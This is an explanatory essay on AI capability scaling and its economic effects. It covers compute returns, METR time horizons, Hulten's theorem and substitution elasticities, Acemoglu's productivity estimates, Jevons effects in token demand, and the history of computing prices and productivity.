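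*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this relationship famous. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. These papers helped persuade AI companies that more computing would reliably produce better models, although their curves also show how quickly the returns diminish.

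Customers care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, was 6 points a year.

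According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. A fivefold rise is about 0.7 of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold rise in training computing since late 2024 has come with a gain of about 20 points, as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. For the non-reasoning models, the gain per tenfold rise was about 9 points.

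Those numbers overstate the effect of computing alone, because training methods and data also improved. Training computing kept growing at roughly the same rate while the index sped up from 6 points a year to 14, so something other than the total amount of training probably caused the jump. The obvious candidate is reasoning, meaning both the training that teaches models to think at length and the extra tokens they then use for each answer.

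The index data stops at the start of September 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. No July or August model in the index beat the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June. The trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August, but that 2-point gap is well within the margin of error.

### Longer reasoning or more training?

A developer can use computing to improve a model's reasoning either by training it with reinforcement learning (RL) or by letting it think for longer when it answers. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the returns from the two methods, using charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models.

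On the AIME mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computing. Ord checks this estimate against o3, a later model, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% as computing for RL training grew 10,000-fold.

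Scaling up RL training was inexpensive at first because companies had used so little of it. Suppose RL uses 1% as much computing as the model's initial training on text. Raising it tenfold increases total training computing from 1.01 units to 1.1, or about 9%. Once RL uses as much computing as the initial training, another tenfold rise takes the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL training had already matched its initial training by July 2025. Ord concluded that inexpensive gains from RL were nearly over and that further progress would have to come mostly from longer thinking, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

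Epoch AI agrees that most gains from RL come with longer answers, and that thinking longer is often more efficient when a model can already solve a problem some of the time. But it notes that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before, however long they thought. It also expects falling prices to make the burden on customers temporary.

Its main objection is to the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had few data points for estimating the slopes. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold rise in computing as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost.

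I expect Ord's ratio to hold up better for the early OpenAI models than for later ones. His forecast of a slowdown had not come true by mid-2026.

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.3 in October 2025, when he published the essay, to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. Longer thinking may account for much of that rise, which would fit his view, but the index doesn't separate its effect from other causes.

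### Whether returns diminish depends on the unit

Progress in chess looks linear when measured in Elo points, but the same results can be expressed as odds. Each tenfold rise in computing multiplies a program's odds against its original version by about four, so the odds are about 16 to 1 after two such rises and 65 to 1 after three.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply this idea to AI agents. Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing n steps is then p^n. The length at which the model has even odds of success is

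H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 10,000 steps | Steps at even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show only a small gain. If employers pay for long tasks, the model's economic value could grow quickly while scores on a benchmark of short questions level off.

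Computing still has diminishing returns under this formula. Task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so if errors fell as slowly as the loss in the earlier example, ten times the computing would increase the length of feasible tasks by only 12%. Long tasks become possible quickly only if the error rate falls much faster than that.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks by giving them a very simple one. Each model received a list that matched common five-letter words with numbers, then a series of those words, and had to keep a running total of their numbers. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the open-weight models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without thinking first. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with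 no sign of diminishing gains, although each model family contained at most four sizes.

One of the formula's assumptions also failed, because the models' accuracy got worse as they went along. The researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model made more mistakes when the record contained more mistakes. Bigger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that used thinking tokens did not.

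Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. When thinking models were required to succeed 80% of the time, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini about 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain why GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps.

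Adding numbers is very different from most paid work, and an ordinary calculator does it perfectly. The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The formula also leaves out a model's ability to notice and fix its mistakes in real work.

### Task length in human hours

METR tests models on tasks that are closer to real work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

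*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

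*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that inputs have also grown exponentially, so exponential progress over time doesn't by itself mean that returns to computing are rising. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by that of training computing gives a rough estimate of those returns. If the horizon doubles every seven months while training computing grows fivefold a year, tasks get about 5.5 times as long with each tenfold rise in computing, which is less than proportional. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they get about 27 times as long, far more than proportional. Both figures include the effects of better algorithms and longer thinking, so the return to training computing alone must be lower.

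The same essay compares the logarithm of task length to an Elo rating for tasks. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose rating equals its own, and each extra point of skill multiplies the length of task it can do by the same factor. If so, the straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's exponential curve could be the same trend in different units. The numbers fit fairly well, since the older trends (6 index points a year and a doubling of task length every seven months) imply 3.5 points per doubling, and the newer ones imply 4.2.

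The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the exponential growth in time horizons in earlier years may reflect models moving through that easier range.

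The trend seems more reliable than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reports that when it revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, finds a similar pace, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months.

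METR's results also show that the simple step formula is only approximate. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it should have had an 80% chance on tasks of about 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 26 minutes. Of the tasks that were about two hours long, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore come from a particular kind of difficulty that a model can't handle, and making it slightly more careful at every step wouldn't help much.

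Human hours are still a better guide to economic value than test scores, because employers pay for hours. But METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and hard-to-specify goals. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and Faisal reports that no model in the November update met the standard on tasks that depend on judgement.

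Even if the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling, each doubling can add less to the share of work it can do. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers an industry in which the fraction of tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Each doubling then halves the fraction of tasks still out of reach. If AI can do half of the tasks now, the next three doublings add 25%, 12.5% and about 6% of the total.

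## Why does a thousandfold price fall not raise productivity a thousandfold?

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that the price of matching the best language models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by the end of 2025. US output per hour has risen only five- or sixfold since 1947. Even if none of the savings from cheaper AI were wasted, productivity would rise far less than a thousandfold, because AI is one input among many. The gain depends on how much of the economy's spending goes to AI and how readily people can substitute it for other inputs.

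### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a simple rule for working out what an improvement in one part of an economy does for the whole. For a small change,

gain in total output ≈ cost share × productivity gain.

If an input makes up 1% of costs and producers learn to make 10% more of it with the same resources, the economy's total output rises by about 0.1%. Hulten's own version applies to industries, weighting each by its sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP).

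To apply the rule, an analyst needs only an input's share of costs and the change in its price. Suppose a bakery spends 1% of its budget on yeast, and yeast gets 10% cheaper. If the bakery changes nothing, it saves 0.1% of its budget. Adjusting the recipe could save a little more, but almost nothing if the bakery was already using the cheapest recipe at the old prices. The analyst can therefore ignore the recipe and everything else about how the bakery works. The argument assumes competitive markets and a price change too small to move the cost share much.

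When an input's price falls a thousandfold, it isn't clear which measure of the fall to multiply by the input's cost share. If that share is 1%, the fall saves 99.9% of the input's cost, and 1% of that is a gain of about 1%. But a dollar now buys 99,900% more of the input, and 1% of that is 999%, which would make output about eleven times as large. Economists usually work with logarithms, and since ln 1,000 is 6.9, that method gives a gain of 7.2%. All three methods give practically the same answer for a 1% price change, but for a thousandfold change each is right for a different kind of economy.

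David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out a correction for larger changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). If s is the cost share and x is the logarithm of the productivity gain, then

log gain in output ≈ s × x + ½ × (change in s per unit of x) × x².

The s × x part is Hulten's rule. The rest is negative if spending on the input shrinks as the input gets cheaper, and positive if spending grows. The size of this second part grows with the square of x, so it hardly matters for small changes but can dominate for big ones.

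When an input gets cheaper but can't easily replace other inputs, its share of spending shrinks, so each further price cut brings a smaller gain. Baqaee and Farhi show the same effect in reverse with the oil shortages of the 1970s. Users couldn't easily replace oil, so its share of spending rose and each further cut in supply did more damage. Allowing for this almost triples the estimated loss of world output.

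### The same price fall at four elasticities

A thousandfold fall is too large even for the corrected formula, so it takes a full model of how people respond. The usual one has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If the input gets 1% cheaper relative to everything else, people use about σ% more of it relative to everything else. The cost of producing one unit of output, compared with its cost before the price fall, is then

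c = [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ)),

where s is the input's original cost share and p is its new price as a fraction of the old one. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes c = p^s. Output per unit of cost is 1 ÷ c.

For an input with a cost share of 1% that gets 1,000 times cheaper, s is 0.01 and p is 0.001.

| Elasticity (σ) | Use of the input per unit of output | Its share of costs afterwards | Total output per unit of cost |
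|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.001% | up 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 31 times as much | 0.03% | up 2.0% |
| 1 | 933 times as much | 1% | up 7.2% |
| 2 | 8,279 times as much | 91% | 11 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0, people use the input in fixed proportions. A car needs one steering wheel, however cheap steering wheels become. After a thousandfold price fall, the economy saves nearly all of the 1% it used to spend on the input, so another thousandfold fall would save only about 0.001% more.

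With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people use 31 times as much of the input when its price falls a thousandfold, so they still spend much less on it. Using more of it in place of other inputs makes the gain a little larger, but even a free input would raise output by only 2.03%.

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. At that value, use grows just enough to offset the lower price, so the cost share stays at 1% and Hulten's rule, in logarithms, holds exactly for a price change of any size. Every tenfold price fall adds 2.3% to output, with no upper limit on the total gain. An exponential fall in price therefore produces steady but slow growth. If the price fell tenfold every year, output would rise 2.3% a year.

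If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the cheap input ends up accounting for 91% of all costs, and output then depends almost entirely on its price. A second thousandfold fall in that price would raise output another 910-fold.

So a thousandfold price fall raises output nearly a thousandfold only if the input already makes up almost all costs. The model is a simplification, though, because no real input has the same elasticity at every price and in every use. AI may substitute very well for a translator's first draft but very poorly for a plumber. As AI gets cheaper, it will spread first through work it can do well, and the elasticity could then fall because most of the remaining work is work it can't do.

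### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how the parts of an economy where productivity doesn't grow become relatively more expensive, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs four players and about the same number of minutes to perform a piece by Beethoven as it did in Beethoven's time. But musicians can take other jobs, and wages in those jobs have risen with productivity, so orchestras have to pay more to keep them. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

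Slow productivity growth in services holds back the whole economy if people still want those services as they become more expensive. Imagine a country with 100 workers, 50 making goods and 50 caring for patients, where people always want the two in equal amounts. If factory productivity rises tenfold and productivity in care stays the same, 9 workers can make the goods and 91 can care for patients, so the country has 1.8 times as much of both. Another tenfold rise in factory productivity increases total output by only 9%, because almost everyone already works in care.

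Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift towards slow-growing industries took about 20 percentage points off total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives the shift as one reason why income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through decades of Moore's law. Computers became vastly more productive, but the productivity of the people working with them rose far less. The essay's other explanation is that new ideas have become harder to find.

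### The bottleneck formula

A similar limit applies within a single job. Suppose a job takes one hour, and AI can't do a fraction r of it. That part still takes r hours. The rest used to take 1 − r hours, and if AI makes it k times faster, it takes (1 − r)/k. Output per hour therefore rises by a factor of

1/(r + (1 − r)/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a more detailed model of this kind to study AI in research, where r is the share of research tasks that people still have to do. The formula assumes that every part of the job remains necessary, so it is again the case where elasticity is zero.

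If r is 0.3, making the automated part 10 times faster cuts the hour to about 22 minutes, a gain of 2.7 times. Making it 1,000 times faster cuts the hour to about 18 minutes, a gain of 3.3 times, so the further hundredfold improvement in the AI saves only about 4 more minutes.

| Share not automated (r) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
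| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Widening what AI can do often brings larger gains than making it faster or cheaper. With a speed-up of 10, lowering r from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the gain from 2.7 to 5.3. No speed-up could produce a gain of 5.3 at r = 0.3. But speed matters more as r gets small. At r = 0.01, an AI that is 1,000 times faster produces about ten times the gain of one that is 10 times faster. Jones finds the same in his model, where large gains need both a smaller r and a larger k.

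The GDPval calculation is an extreme case, with review and rework putting r at about 0.85 and capping the gain at 1.18 times.

Productivity growth therefore depends heavily on how fast r shrinks. In one scenario in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If no tasks were automated at the start, r would take 24 years to fall to 0.1, so productivity couldn't rise tenfold any sooner, whatever happened to prices. The essay also considers AI taking over 75% of the remaining tasks each year, which would bring r down to 0.1 in less than two years. It calls that assumption very aggressive and notes that automation has spread slowly and steadily over the last 80 years.

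The formula can underestimate the productivity gain because it holds the mix of tasks fixed. If document review becomes cheap, a law firm might take on cases it would once have turned away, and so do more document review. A firm can also redesign a job to remove a slow step. But the formula can also overestimate the gain, because it assumes that AI adds no new work. Any time people spend writing instructions for the model and checking its output belongs in r.

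### From tasks to GDP

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on the economy comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) applies Hulten's theorem. His estimate doesn't start from what businesses spend on AI, which was tiny at the time. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimated that by mid-2025 enterprises were spending $8.4 billion on access to language models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's own software call a model. That equals about 0.03% of the US economy. Spending has grown a lot since, but with a cost share that small, even a large price cut would barely matter to existing users.

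The bigger gain comes when AI takes over work that people used to do. Acemoglu therefore starts from the cost of that work:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Each part is the product of two numbers. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by economic importance, and businesses are assumed to find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, so the share of tasks affected is 4.6%. Early experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27% on the tasks where people use it. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, so the total cost saving on them is 14.4%.

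Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. GDP would grow somewhat more than TFP because businesses would also invest in new equipment. MIT Sloan puts Acemoglu's GDP estimate at about 1% over the decade, compared with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7% for the world.

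Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The low end nearly matches Acemoglu's result, and the high end is almost 19 times his result.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
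| Tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 68% | 3.4 |
| Share of those worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 80% | 3.5 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 12.4% | 19 |

The top two rows account for about 85% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The economists disagree mainly about how many tasks businesses will use AI for. They use the same theory and nearly agree on how much AI helps with a task.

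Acemoglu's inputs look low for the AI of late 2026. The 19.9% comes from ratings that researchers made in 2023, before AI agents could complete long software projects. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom-built system. Renting a language model by the token has much lower set-up costs. But 68% and 80% could still be too high, because a firm may have to reorganise an office before AI's help with a task is worth having.

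A lower AI price mainly raises the 23% in the formula, because it makes more tasks worth handing over to AI. If AI became free and businesses used it for every task it could help with, that figure would rise to 100% and Acemoglu's TFP gain would increase from 0.66% to 2.9%. A larger gain would require AI to save more of people's time on each task or help with more kinds of task. If it did all the labour in the 19.9% of tasks, the gain would be about 11%.

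Neither estimate based on this formula includes everything AI could do. *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that Acemoglu's paper sets aside the most important channels, especially research. It suggests that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries using large amounts of computing. That is a fair criticism of using 0.66% as a forecast for AI as a whole. The method is sound for estimating the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply, but the accuracy of the result depends on the four numbers that go into it.

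Aghion and Bunel also make an estimate without the formula. They assume that AI will have effects similar to those of electricity in the 1920s or computers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This estimate would include gains from new products and new ways of organising work, but it depends on AI's effects being similar to those of the earlier technologies.

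### The Jevons effect

Jevons observed that more efficient engines raised Britain's coal use, which happened only because demand responded strongly enough. Suppose a new engine does the same work with half the coal, halving the fuel cost. Total coal use rises only if people then want more than twice as much work. This requires a price elasticity of demand above 1, meaning a 1% price cut raises the quantity demanded by more than 1%.

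The same threshold applies to AI: total spending rises when tokens get cheaper only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In November 2026, paid token use rose 79% from October while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose just 8%, compared with 40% the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Dividing the log increase in use by the log decrease in price gives an elasticity of about 1.2, only just above the threshold.

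The article doesn't name a source for the numbers, but they probably come from JPMorgan's monthly tracking of OpenRouter. The summary of JPMorgan's September report in 赵's *AI需求分化* covers the same measures, including token use, average prices and rents for the same three Nvidia chips. OpenRouter's own figures also agree. EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November.

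Over the whole year, the effect was much stronger. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that between early January and late November, paid token use grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, while the average price fell 84%. Those figures imply an elasticity of 2.2.

However, dividing growth in use by the fall in price measures the response to price only if nothing else changed. Models also became more capable, new customers joined the platform, and AI agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried about 24 times as many tokens as the average human request. Much of what agents send is repeated text, so token counts can rise much faster than useful work.

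The average price also fell partly because people changed what they bought. It fell 25% in September, which JPMorgan's analysts attributed both to price cuts on particular models and to a shift towards cheap ones, 赵 reports.

Estimates that try to isolate the effect of price are lower. Demirer and colleagues compared sales at companies that sell access to the same model as their prices changed from day to day, and found an elasticity just above 1. When one company cuts its price, some of its extra sales come from rivals offering the same model, so total demand for AI should respond less than that. The researchers conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, though they couldn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

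Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, estimates an average price elasticity of 0.78 for individual AI products, so a seller that cut its price would usually lose revenue. Customers did switch between products, but switching among open-source models or among proprietary ones was about 15 times as strong as switching between the two groups.

These are short-run estimates, and developers need time to redesign their products. Over several years, cheap tokens could make new products possible, and demand would respond more. During 2025, customers also used falling prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant that year, even as the price of any given level of ability fell sharply.

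By late 2026 this seems to have weakened. Ramp's Kharazian told Phillips that businesses could do a lot of work with a fairly cheap model, and that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. If even the heaviest users can't find enough new work to spend their savings on, their demand for AI may have an elasticity below 1, at least for now.

The elasticity of demand helps estimate productivity gains because, for an input with a small cost share, it nearly equals the elasticity of substitution. Almost all of any increase in such an input's use comes from replacing other inputs. In the earlier example, with a 1% cost share, a thousandfold price fall raises output by 3.6% if the elasticity is 0.78 and by 16% if it is 1.2. Estimates that look close together can therefore imply very different gains, and the OpenRouter data aren't precise enough to show which is right.

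### What AI's share of income could reveal

National accounts may eventually provide a better estimate. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat AI as a form of capital made up of software, data and computing power. They propose tracking the share of income that goes to its owners, along with its rental price, which is what a business pays to use a given amount of it for a given time. If businesses minimise their costs, the two are linked by

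ln(AI's income share ÷ labour's income share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price of AI).

Suppose AI capital earns $1 for every $50 that workers earn, and its rental price then falls tenfold while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, AI's income drops to $1 for every $158 of wages. If σ is 1, the ratio stays at 1 to 50. If σ is 1.5, AI earns $1 for every $16 of wages. If AI's share of income rose while its price fell, that would suggest that σ is above 1 and that further price falls will matter more and more.

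The rental price should reflect what the AI can do, so it differs from the rent for a chip, which rose in 2026. For a business that owns its AI capital, the price of using it for a year is

purchase price × (required return + depreciation + yearly fall in the price of new capital).

The last term accounts for the money an owner loses when an equally good replacement gets cheaper. (The draft's main formula has a minus sign in front of this term, but the calculation in its footnote gives a plus.) A $100,000 server with a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15% costs about $56,000 a year to use if the price of an equivalent new server falls by a third each year. More than half of that is the loss from falling prices.

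Most businesses rent AI through the cloud, so they don't pay a purchase price for the capital behind it. Bontadini and colleagues show that in a competitive market the price of the service falls at the same rate as the price of that capital, so a quality-adjusted price of AI services can be used to track both. This measure would be misleading during a price war, when sellers cut their margins but the cost of the capital hasn't changed.

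The income share is even harder to measure. When an insurance company rents AI from a cloud provider, national accounts usually record the payment as an ordinary purchase, like electricity, instead of as income from capital the insurer uses. The income shows up in the cloud provider's profits, so AI seems to matter only in the software industry. A few companies also make most of the investment in frontier models, so an elasticity calculated from national totals could mostly reflect how OpenAI or Google combines engineers and chips. That may have little to do with how an insurer replaces clerks.

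Even with perfect data, the estimate could be wrong, because the equation holds only if AI can do the same range of work throughout. If a new model can do tasks that the old one couldn't, AI's income share may rise without any change in price, and the estimated elasticity would then be too high.

Timing can bias the estimate in the other direction. A company may need to retrain staff, change who approves what, and rewrite its procedures before AI is much use. Bontadini and colleagues call the result organisational capital, and national accounts leave out much of it. While companies are still building it up, AI's share of income will be lower than it would eventually be at the same price, so the estimate of σ will be too low.

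Even if we knew the correct σ, we couldn't tell how much output would rise, because AI might spread mostly through tasks that were never holding production back. Bontadini and colleagues' trial price index for AI services, on its own, suggests that AI will spread widely in the years ahead. Their estimates of how businesses substitute between inputs are less encouraging. They are consistent with an economy in which companies have not yet reorganised enough and the slowest tasks still limit the rest.

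## What did cheaper computers do to productivity?

Computing has been getting rapidly cheaper since the 1940s, but for decades this had no obvious effect on US productivity, measured as output per hour. Productivity growth then picked up sharply around 1995 and slowed again about ten years later. Economists still disagree about how much of either change came from computers.

### The price of a calculation since 1850

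Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Machines built before the Second World War did little but add, so he rated them by how quickly they added. For later computers he used formulas that also include memory, and then benchmark programs for tasks such as playing chess or recognising images.

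Linking such different measures could easily go wrong over a trillionfold change. A colleague of Nordhaus checked the result by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion for the same machine in Nordhaus's linked index.

By 2006, computers were 1.7 trillion times faster than manual calculation, and the price of a calculation had fallen about 7 trillion-fold after adjusting for general inflation. The price fell 76 trillion-fold relative to the cost of labour, which rose a lot over the same period.

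Almost all of this happened after about 1944, when the ancestors of modern computers began to replace mechanical calculators. In 1909, a clerk with a Burroughs adding machine could add a column of figures only six times as fast as a clerk without one. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the US Army's most expert calculator operator in Japan and won four of five contests.

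Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which are much larger than ordinary percentages when prices fall quickly. A logarithmic fall of 69.3% a year means the price halves each year, because e^(−0.693) is 0.5. The table converts his rates for each decade to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Logarithmic fall per year | Ordinary fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.06-fold |
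| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 36% | 91-fold |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 35% | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 30% | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 19% | 9-fold |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 52% | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 440-fold |

Official statistics show a much slower decline than Nordhaus's estimates. His price of computing fell about 40% a year from 1969 to 2005, while the official US price indexes for computers, which cover slightly different years, fell 16% to 27% a year. In logarithmic terms, the annual declines were 50.7% for Nordhaus's measure and 18% to 31% for the official indexes.

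One reason is that government statisticians adjusted for the parts in a computer, such as its memory and disk drive, rather than for how quickly it did a job. Another is that much of a computer does no computing. In late 2005 an $809 Dell desktop contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered things like the case, drives and pre-loaded software, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Nordhaus thinks this second reason matters more. The official price index for semiconductors alone fell 50.5% a year from 1990 to 2004, which supports him because it is close to his own estimate that the price of computing fell 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. But a business has to buy the whole machine, so the slower official figure may be a reasonable guide to what the business gained.

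### Solow's remark

Growth in US output per hour did not track the fall in computing prices. Output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, according to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2007). Growth was only about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to 1995, according to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). It then averaged 3.2% from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2004 to 2015, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017). So productivity grew quickly when few firms had a computer, and slowly between 1985 and 1995, when the price of computing fell faster than in any other decade Nordhaus studied.

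In July 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize later that year for his work on growth, wrote in a *New York Times* book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark made the contrast famous, and economists now call it the Solow paradox. Some thought the gains were simply late. Paul Krugman rejected that idea in 1993 and added that productivity growth might even decline.

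The statistics were also slow to show the recovery. Jorgenson and colleagues checked old official releases and found that the estimate of productivity growth in 1996 rose from an initial 0.8% in early 1997 to 1.9% a year later and 2.7% by 2007. The Congressional Budget Office raised its forecast of productivity growth from 1.2% a year in January 1997 to 2.7% four years later.

A simple answer to Solow is that computers were only a small share, by value, of what businesses owned in 1987. By Nordhaus's count, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000. Even very fast improvement in such a small part of the economy adds little to overall productivity.

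Nordhaus estimates that the computer power available per hour of work rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005, while output per hour roughly tripled. Businesses keep buying computing until one more unit is worth no more than it costs, so as the price plunged, they moved on to less and less valuable uses. Nordhaus thinks the value of an extra calculation probably fell about as fast as its price.

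### Making computers and using them

Growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered in 1957, puts numbers on this answer. Computers can raise measured productivity in two places. Companies that make them get far more computing out of the same labour and materials, which counts as TFP growth. Companies that buy them give each worker more computing, which counts as growth in capital per hour. The contributions are roughly

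using computers: computers' share of income × growth in computer capital per hour

making computers: computer makers' share of output × their TFP growth.

The income share is large relative to the value of the machines because computers lose value quickly. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculate that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68% of its value in a year to be worth buying, and half of that made up for the falling price of new machines.

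Computers added little to output growth at first. In the early 1990s the stock of business computers grew about 17% a year but accounted for only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly output growth. Software and communication equipment brought the total to about half a point. Investment rose sharply in the late 1990s, and the total reached 1.1 points.

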